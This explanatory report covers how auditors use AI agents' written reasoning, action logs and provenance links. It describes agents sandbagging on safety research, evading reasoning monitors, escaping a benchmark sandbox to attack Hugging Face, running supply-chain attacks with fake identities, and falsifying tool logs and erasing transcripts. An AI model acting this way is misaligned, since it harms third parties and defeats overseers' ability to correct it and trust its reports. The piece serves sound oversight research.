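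Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so it lacked the evidence the monitor needed. On three sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer passages of matching length.

The gap did not close on two other sets. One consists of health questions that include a patient's opinion. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but its reasoning contains what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra, released in September 2026, therefore still has the problem seen in older experiments with hints. Oddly, its final answers on these questions cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An auditor who looked for motives only in the reasoning could miss one that the agent had told the user about.

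A model's wording can also make a broken constraint harder to spot. In a coding test that a model could pass only by breaking a constraint, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly about bypassing it, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code modularization. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate, but a reader who searched the log for words like "bypass" would miss workarounds described this way.

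The card also measures how well a model can control its reasoning when someone asks it to. The test pairs ordinary questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the models followed the instruction in these shares of cases:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
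| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Low scores are better for an auditor, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning, but not that it habitually does. Astra was following harmless instructions, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it based that finding partly on reading Astra's reasoning. The figures are for GPT-6 Astra, not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

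Models from companies other than OpenAI can also control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test did not yet exist. For some time, then, auditors may have been reading reasoning that the model could control.

A model's control over its written reasoning matters even without deliberate concealment. If a developer tells an agent to keep its reasoning brief and professional, a model with good control might comply by leaving out its doubts. In one of OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately less. The auditor therefore needs the standing instructions alongside the reasoning, including any mention of monitoring.

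### How a decision can leave no text

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Only the chosen token is added to the text. The numbers stay inside the model, which can use them to calculate later tokens, and the harness never receives them. Within these layers, a model can compare two suppliers or detect that an approval is missing, and then write only its decision.

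Writing helps a model when a problem needs more sequential steps than its layers can compute in one pass. In the greatest-common-divisor example, each division depends on the remainder from the one before. The model can write down the first remainder, 147, and read it back for the next step. A more capable model can complete more steps before it has to write anything.

Zaman and Srivastava looked for traces of this unwritten computation with a technique called the logit lens, which converts the numbers at a middle layer into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. They applied it to reasoning that never mentioned the Stanford professor. At some positions, the five most likely words included words from the hint. These positions were often close to the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", or at the start of a numbered step. The results do not show how common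 such traces are, because the analysis covered only positions where hint words appeared. They also do not prove that the model used those words. They do show that a hint can be active inside a model while the model writes about something else.

Astra could still do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning, including some that required it to answer immediately with a number. According to the card, tests at the UK AI Security Institute indicate that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but Astra can still write almost no reasoning when it is switched on.

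OpenAI found that this ability and control over reasoning tend to rise together. One example suggests why. When OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else, Astra's reasoning described a quiet room with a mug near the window, but its answer was still correct. Astra could write about anything in its reasoning because recalling a fact takes no written steps.

The cause of the change is unclear, and OpenAI is still investigating it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that makes its traces harder to read. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes do not explain Astra's greater control, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training.

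Models seem limited in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside text about something else. If it can't, its unwritten decisions are confined to tasks it can do without written steps. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* counts this among the card's unjustified claims, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove it absent. But Zvi's account of Gemini 4 Argon also suggests a limit, since that model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning but performs worse on hard tasks when it does.

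This limit gives auditors only partial protection, because the decisions they usually want to examine may take little reasoning. For example, an agent may need pages of reasoning to rebuild a database but almost none to decide that it is allowed to delete the old one.

### When the reasoning states a motive

A stated motive is useful evidence, especially when it reflects badly on the agent. In an example from OpenAI, a model is told not to use code for its calculations. In its reasoning, the model considers using code anyway, asks whether anyone could tell, concludes that they would see it, and decides to obey. A log of its actions would show only that it followed instructions. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, similarly reproduces the reasoning of a model that was reward hacking while repairing a code repository.

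Raw reasoning can also show what an agent noticed. In simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often asked the user for permission to act and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. According to the OpenAI card, the raw reasoning in some runs showed that Astra recognized these messages as automated. This rules out, for those runs, an explanation that an auditor might infer from the actions alone, that Astra mistook the messages for approval.

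The auditor can be more certain that an idea appeared in the text before an action than that it caused the action, which is an inference. A model may raise a possibility and reject it, or mention a hint that didn't affect its decision. The inference is stronger if the reasoning connects the motive to the action, if the action then follows, and if rerunning the agent without the supposed cause changes the result. If the auditor has only a summary of the reasoning, the model's original wording is also uncertain.

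A respectable motive in a model's written reasoning deserves less trust than a discreditable one, because training and instructions can both push a model towards reasoning that looks good. The health questions show how easily a model can give a sound argument in place of what really influenced its answer. If an agent writes that it paid an invoice because the invoice matched the order, the auditor can confirm the match in the log, but the match doesn't show whether something else was decisive.

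### When the reasoning is silent

When a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a possible cause of its decision, the omission is stronger evidence against that cause the more often the model mentions such causes when they do affect its decisions. The table assumes a 50% chance, before the auditor reads the reasoning, that the hidden cause affected the decision. It also assumes that the reasoning never mentions a cause that had no effect.

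| Model and behaviour | Cases the reasoning mentions | Chance of a hidden cause if the reasoning is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a hint | 25% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1, using a hint | 39% | 38% |
| Google's run, reward hacking, start of training | 88.8% | 10% |
| Google's run, reward hacking, end of training | 63.6% | 27% |

At the start of Google's run, silence in the written reasoning would have been fairly reassuring. By the end, the risk when the reasoning was silent was nearly three times as high, and an auditor couldn't have seen the change from a single transcript. To rely on silence, an auditor therefore needs a rate measured for that version of the model and that kind of behaviour, and providers rarely publish one.

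Without such a rate, the auditor can treat a motive's absence from the reasoning as some evidence against it when the reasoning is long, the task required written steps, and acting on the motive would have needed planning. Empty or very short reasoning isn't evidence for or against a motive, since a model may write little simply because the decision was easy. If an agent paid a supplier without approval and its reasoning never mentions approval, the auditor can't tell from the reasoning whether the model overlooked the rule or ignored it. The auditor can still use the approval log to determine whether the payment broke the rule.

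## Experiments on whether reviewers do better with fuller records

Even accurate reasoning helps an audit only if the reviewer draws the right conclusion from it. To test this, researchers give a reviewer two versions of the same runs, one with only the actions (tool calls, results and final answer) and one that adds the model's written reasoning. They already know which runs broke a rule, so they can count how many of those the reviewer misses with each version. The reviewer is usually another language model, so the results apply more directly to automated review than to human auditors.

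### Tasks where the reasoning helped

Some early evidence comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), in which a second language model read the reasoning of models that could cheat on coding tasks and effectively flagged the cheating. The cheating models often stated their plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI adds that a person can't practically check more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

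Suppose an agent has to write a function that calculates delivery dates. Its code looks up stored answers for the twelve dates in the tests and guesses the rest. A reviewer who sees only the code could mistake the stored answers for a way to save time, and has to notice that they match the tests. If the reviewer can also read the agent's reasoning, and the agent wrote there that the general rule was too hard and that stored answers would do, the reviewer only has to confirm that the code contains them.

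OpenAI has since built 13 evaluations across 24 environments to measure monitorability, and found that monitoring reasoning is far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. A company with a good action log may see a smaller gain from monitoring reasoning, because an output can contain much less than a full list of actions. The answer to a multiple-choice question, for instance, is a single letter. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), tests presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, also found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that a reviewer with only the actions had missed.

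### A test where it made the reviewer worse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite result in a simulated security exercise. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed runs in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of these runs when it had only the actions, and 51% when it also had the raw reasoning.

According to Exame, OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of runs nor a cause for the decline. If both percentages come from the same runs and are rounded to whole numbers, there were at least 37 runs, the smallest number that fits both (7 misses out of 37 is 19%, and 19 out of 37 is 51%). With 37 independent runs, a gap this large would arise by chance at most about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless many runs were near copies of each other.

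A bigger gap is that these figures cover only violating runs. A reviewer could catch every violation by flagging every run, so the number of innocent runs it flags also matters. In the table below, the figures for violating runs match AISI's result, but those for innocent runs are invented.

| Record | Violating runs flagged, out of 100 | Innocent runs flagged, out of 900 | Share of flags that are correct |
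|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 81 | 90 | 47% |
| Actions and raw reasoning | 49 | 9 | 84% |

If the real figures looked like this, the reasoning would have made the reviewer more cautious about accusing the agent. A company that must investigate every flag by hand might prefer the second reviewer, while one that must find every unauthorised payment would want the first. If the reasoning left the number of false alarms unchanged, the second reviewer would be worse. OpenAI's monitorability scores for Astra account for both misses and false alarms, so they are easier to interpret than a miss rate alone.

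### OpenAI's condition on the raw reasoning

OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. Exame reports that AISI thinks this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which would make their failures correlated.

A shared blind spot can't fully explain the result, because the same model reviewed both versions of the record. The blind spot would have to be specific to the reasoning. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra might accept its predecessor's arguments because it would have produced similar ones.

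The obvious check is to give the same records to another company's model. This simple experiment could have helped explain a worrying result, but OpenAI's confidentiality request ruled it out while the request applied. The request was presumably meant to keep the text away from competitors, but it also excluded open-weight models, which AISI could have run on its own machines without sending the text to anyone.

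### Violations that leave no trace in the reasoning

A model's reasoning can't help a reviewer if it contains no evidence of the violation. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes how OpenAI met this problem when Astra did poor work on safety research. Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

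OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Comparing runs revealed this difference, which a reviewer could hardly have found in a single run, even with a complete record, because a run that completes few items looks like an ordinary failure.

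Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap from about six points to about nine. Marcus Williams, a researcher whom Zvi quotes, sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Astra's reasoning sometimes included a brief ethical doubt, but a reviewer who flagged every such doubt would raise many false alarms.

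Other runs contain no reasoning to read. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings consisted only of tool calls. For those runs, the fuller record is the same as the action log.

Missing evidence also makes it harder to compare models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of correct flags depends on two things:

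flags = violations × share of violations caught.

If the monitor correctly flagged 80 violations by Sol and 40 by Astra, and it caught 80% of Sol's violations, then Sol committed 100. Astra would have committed 50 if the monitor caught the same share of its violations, or 100 if it caught only 40%. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the view that Astra behaves better, but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The flag counts alone can't show how much of the difference comes from better behavior and how much from missed violations.

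For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI counted how often models cheated in its evaluations, using an automated monitor that read both their reasoning and their actions. AISI estimated how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, and it treats the counts as lower bounds.

### Text that excuses the action

In the delivery-date example, the cheating is hard to see in the code but easy to see in the reasoning. However, a reviewer with a list of permitted targets can find an attack on a forbidden target in the tool calls. In that case, the reasoning adds less information and may contain an excuse for the attack.

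AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra contain one such excuse, an automated reply that Astra sometimes took as approval, although it was only an instruction to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer who read about an approval might let the run pass, but one who saw only an attack on an outside project probably wouldn't. The 19% and 51% results may come from other runs, so this explanation for them is possible but not established.

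The same reasoning can also be evidence against the agent. Financial Express reports that Astra often recognised the scope of the task in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway. A careful reviewer would give that admission more weight than the excuse, but any such admissions evidently didn't help the reviewer in AISI's test enough to offset whatever misled it.

Reviewers may also excuse an agent that writes that its target is probably simulated, because they may decide that no harm was done. In a November study that Exame describes, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one evaluation, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analysed from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If this excuse contributed to AISI's result, the effect should be smaller in real use.

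*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a Science News article, describes research suggesting that monitors are liable to miss misbehaviour when most of the evidence for it lies in the reasoning. This complicates the encouraging results from coding. Candid reasoning is most useful when the actions are hard to interpret, but innocent-looking reasoning is also most dangerous then, because the reviewer has little else to check it against.

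Text can also mislead simple software. Shah and Kathrotia describe a checker that judged where data came from by reading labels inside tool outputs. With a single planted line, it missed most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The corrected checker ignored origin labels in the text and matched each result to the call that produced it. A reviewer can likewise check a claimed approval against the approval log.

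### Longer records

Raw reasoning also makes a record longer, so the lines that reveal a violation make up less of what the reviewer reads. This could have worsened the reviewer's performance in AISI's test even if the reasoning contained no excuses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the text and running the review again.

| Change to the reasoning | Expected result if length is the cause | Expected result if excuses are the cause |
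|---|---|---|
| Replace it with unrelated text of the same length | Misses stay near 51% | Misses fall towards 19% |
| Keep only the passages that justify the action | Misses fall towards 19% | Misses stay near 51% |
| Replace those passages with neutral text of the same length | Misses stay near 51% | Misses fall towards 19% |

Both causes could contribute, and the results would then fall between these extremes. Repeating the test with another company's model as the reviewer would show whether the problem is specific to OpenAI's models.

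In the meantime, a company can reduce the risk by having the reviewer judge each run from the actions alone and record a verdict before it reads the reasoning. The reasoning can then add a flag but never remove one. On AISI's runs, this method would miss at most 19% of violations, the share missed from the actions alone, and fewer if the reasoning exposed any of those. It would also raise more false alarms, up to 99 innocent runs out of 900 with the invented figures above.

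Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers some support for keeping both kinds of evidence even with the newest models. It says monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they observe both reasoning and actions. But it also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and Zvi expects monitoring of reasoning to lose much of its value.

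### Finding the step that went wrong

Once an auditor knows that a run failed, they have to find the step responsible, which is much harder in a long record. Who&When tests whether automated reviewers can identify the step that caused a failure, using logs from systems where several agents work together. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of three initial methods was right in only 14.2% of cases. TRAIL, a similar test, uses logs in which people have marked the errors, and models that could read long inputs did poorly at locating them. These are early results, so they aren't a reliable estimate of how well current models would do.

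The task is difficult because an error may first become visible long after it occurs. Suppose an agent reads a price of $900 at step 6 and records it as €900. Every later step looks right given its input, including step 41, where the agent uses that figure to report a loss that the company never made. Reading the reasoning may not help, because the agent did not detect the mistake and would have written about a price of €900 without expressing any doubt.

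Here the auditor needs a way to trace the figure back to its source. With links between pieces of text and their sources, Shah and Kathrotia could trace roughly twice as many planted faults to the right step, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the records rather than the reviewers.

### Links from claims to evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that adds such links to a coding agent's log. Each link has a type. A script "uses" data and "produces" a table, the table is "checked_by" a test, and the result "supports" a claim. An auditor starts from a claim in the agent's final report and works backwards. A claim without a supporting link deserves a closer look. In one example, an agent analyses hourly air-quality data, and a reviewer can trace a finding through a plot and tables to the original measurements.

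The system has three layers. Ordinary code builds the bottom layer by copying the transcript and extracting individual records, such as messages and tool calls. A language model then groups related records into units of work, groups those units into phases, and adds the links. The bottom layer is therefore evidence, while everything above it is interpretation and may be wrong. If the model links a claim to a test that did not really check it, a hurried reviewer could accept the claim. To guard against this, the system lets the reviewer open the original records. It also keeps a log of how it built the links, which helps to distinguish the agent's mistakes from the system's.

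Companies could use LEDGER even if their providers withhold raw reasoning, because its links mainly connect actions, files and checks. It also stores reasoning summaries when they exist.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate it on two sessions, one in data analysis and one in coding. These show what a reviewer can trace, but two demonstrations can't establish that reviewers find more faults or work faster. The earlier test on trading strategies is better evidence that structure helps. In that test, a model found more than twice as much of the requested evidence when the same files were arranged by stage and linked together.

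### A decision record and an admission log

A record can also answer more questions because it contains more of the right information. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compares a log of accepted and refused requests, known as an admission log, with a decision record that also stores the alternatives. In Chernov's running example, a compliance officer asks a system to prepare a regulatory report from a dataset. The decision record would contain the following:

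| Part of the record | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Prepare a regulatory report for dataset D |
| Rules | Versions of the rules on data location, access and cost |
| Context | Region, cost limit and sensitivity of the data |
| Options considered | The dataset's own summary tool, a US-hosted service, a cheaper cloud model and a job on the company's own machines |
| Options rejected, with reasons | For instance, the US-hosted service, if a rule required the data to stay in another region |

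An admission log would contain the verdict on whichever option the system proposed. An auditor could learn from it that the system refused the US-hosted service, but not that another option would have complied with the rules.

Chernov tested a prototype on existing sets of access rules and found that the decision record contained answers to all six audit questions, while the admission log contained answers to two. Chernov wrote the questions and designed the record, so a high score is unsurprising. A different auditor might ask about something the record omits, such as whether the chosen service ran. The comparison also didn't measure how often reviewers find the answers a record contains.

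The finding that every decision in the test could be reproduced from its record alone is more persuasive, because it does not depend on the choice of questions. The prototype's verdicts also matched the published ones in all 42 cases that its rule language could express from a library that Chernov did not write, although the language could express only 28 of that library's 49 policies. A second set of rules exposed three defects in the model. One was an assumption that anything not forbidden was allowed, which would have reversed every authorisation policy and could have led a system to make wrong decisions even if its records were complete.

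The test covered choices that follow fixed rules, where the reason for rejecting an option is the rule it broke. It did not measure how the system ranks the options that pass. If a language model did the ranking, the recorded reasons would be open to the same doubts as any other written reasoning.

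## Incident investigations that relied on stored agent runs

Investigators of a real incident have to use logs that nobody designed for the purpose to work out which runs broke a rule, whereas researchers running an experiment on reviewers know this in advance. The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test, and three investigations later reconstructed it from different records.

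### The attack

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it from 7 July. They had no direct internet access and were not supposed to communicate with each other. Some of their tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August incident report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

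On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service meant for downloading software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Agents also got onto the internet and found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed by accident. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Most of them ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

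Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

### Two records that could check each other

OpenAI then invited investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on two records. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries the investigators reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning.

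The message board and the transcripts overlap, because posting a message was an action that should appear in the transcript of the agent that posted it. To test how complete their transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues took random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that posted each one.

| Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Result of the test |
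|---|---|---|
| About 285 | Search for signs of the intrusion | Writer found for 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| About 1,300 | Added ExploitGym runs that mentioned the message board | Exact action found for 93 of 100 messages, and the agent for 6 more |

OpenAI later found the writers of 6 of those 15 messages, and its own larger test suggested that the smaller set held roughly 30% of the activity. Most of the attack was missing from that set, although its hundreds of long transcripts had looked like plenty of evidence. A hash chain inside each transcript would not have revealed the problem, because entire transcripts were missing.

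Anyone could post under any name on the board, and at least one agent impersonated another by accident. With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message to its writer, and they found that a name usually belonged to one agent. This let them follow chains of delegation. In 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

The board is also imperfect evidence because agents had gained administrator access to the service that held it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so they could have deleted or edited messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try this but saw none succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered. However, they did not have the transcripts from the last days before the copy, and no outside party held hashes of the earlier messages to check the copy against.

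### What the reasoning added

Hugging Face's investigators had a record of the attackers' actions but not of their reasoning. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the agent wanted to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks. The conclusion was sensible, and the investigators presented it as an inference.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had little need for stolen answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

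To measure this, Wijk and colleagues had AI reviewers label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
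| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The reviewers judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or other runs. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that the two motives are hard to separate, because a record of someone else's run could contain a solution or show how the scorer had treated it. Hugging Face's inference was therefore more incomplete than wrong. OpenAI also had the reasoning, and its report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The stronger evidence for the scorer as the main motive is that the agents could already compute the flags, which doesn't depend on the labels.

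The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any check of their transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had computed. It would be hard to tell from the commands alone why hundreds of agents with a passing answer attacked another company instead of submitting it, but their reasoning and some of the messages on the board explain why.

The reasoning also showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task.

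An auditor can decide from the agents' actions alone that they broke a rule. Knowing whether the agents understood their limits matters more for preventing the next incident. Clearer instructions might stop an agent that misunderstands its limits, but they are less likely to stop one that understands them and carries on.

Some findings concern things that agents did not do. One agent stayed out of the attack after reasoning that it was malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. An auditor who saw only the actions would know that no agent alerted a human, but not that so few had considered it in their reasoning.

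These statements are more credible because they reflect badly on their source, but they still do not prove what caused the behaviour. The natural test would be to rerun the agents with solvable tasks, or without the message board, and see whether they still attacked. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

OpenAI's figures offer some evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits the agents' explanation that impossible tasks drove them to look for ways to cheat.

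### Missing times and missing stretches

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators it could not reconstruct them in the time available. Without these timestamps, an investigator can see the order of events within one run but not across runs, and so cannot tell which agent copied which.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the times of transcript entries from moments when the agent happened to see the time, for instance in a reply from a web server. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:10 at entry 150. Entry 120 is two fifths of the way between them, so the estimate is 14:04. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off.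 The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours.

OpenAI's report includes its own table of timed events, which allows a further check.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| Hugging Face server first returns private data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
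| First command runs on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The agreement is reassuring, but the reports are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. The reports also differ on how many working credentials the agent found in the 10 July event. Wijk and colleagues report two, while OpenAI reports 14.

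Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the run. When an agent's container reset, its recent activity was erased from both its memory and the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it saw messages from itself that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts stopped too early, and one message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after its writer's transcript ended.

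The transcripts cover slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. That is enough to describe the attack, but some important parts are missing, including the ends of runs, where agents submit their answers. Wijk and colleagues did not establish which cheating methods the agents finally used.

Gaps are also more worrying when an agent has a reason to create them. Some agents hoped to trigger a reset that would erase the part of their transcript that showed the flag. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful reset would have removed part of the evidence that it had happened.

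### Logged commands that were not what ran

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%. They had interfered with the system that ran their tools, so the transcript could show a different command from the one that had run, or a result that the command had not produced. In one test, the logged command should have printed a particular word, but the logged result is a different one.

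The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one such call. The share of all commands must be far smaller, because every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small experiment. The cases were also easy to spot. In their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the scorer and did not mention human investigators. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, though they point out that they would not be able to detect a good enough falsification. They think agents capable of one would also have left some half-successful attempts. This is plausible, but their AI reviewers missed some of the crude cases.

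A transcript records the model's requests and the results returned. If the agent controls the machine that carries out those requests, the results can be false even when the harness logs them accurately, and a hash chain would preserve the false entry. Replaying the command would expose a crude falsification like the one above, but not one where the true result depended on a live server that has since changed. For important actions, an auditor therefore needs a second record from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as network logs or the logs of the system it acted on.

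Auditors normally use an agent's actions to check its reasoning, but in this case the raw reasoning showed that some of the logged actions were false. Although the agents put great effort into altering their tool calls, a search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to falsify its reasoning, and several wrote excitedly that a test had worked. Reasoning may become a less reliable check if agents come to expect someone to read it.

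Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, but OpenAI states in its report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

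### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset.

The agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company had investigated, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Outside readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account of those matters.

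OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty to be published. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased many of the others and marked the parts they weren't sure they had understood. They left out at least one passage, about whether an agent thought its falsified tool calls would fool the scorer, because they couldn't quote it and weren't confident enough to paraphrase it.

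Like a customer who receives a reasoning summary, readers can't compare the paraphrase of those passages with the original. But they do know that the people who wrote it were independent of OpenAI and had read the original. The report also opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the redactions could have changed the findings.

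Wijk and colleagues write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

Time seems to have limited the investigation more than secrecy did. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts on their first visit and didn't receive the nearly complete set until their third. On that third visit they also discovered the successful falsifications and learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name. They couldn't consult the transcripts after leaving the offices, and they admit in several footnotes that they couldn't go back to confirm a detail. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the two days originally planned, the public would have received a much weaker account.

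### AI reviewers and their mistakes

This record was too long for people to read in full. If the average transcript held 5 million tokens, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 160 years to finish all 1,300 transcripts. AI agents could read them all once in about 16 minutes at the highest processing rate OpenAI allowed. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

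These reviewers made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and only follow-up work and a later search specifically for tampering revealed them.

The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose run they were reading. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a temporary diagnostic. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When Wijk and colleagues asked another AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the account might be too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board. This second reviewer treated the attackers' consent as permission,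 and so accepted an excuse it found in the transcript. The same weakness may have affected AISI's test, in which a reviewer missed more violations when it could read the reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. Since nobody had that much time, the practical remedy is to have people check the most important passages, which Wijk and colleagues did where they could.

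### The attack as Hugging Face and OpenAI saw it

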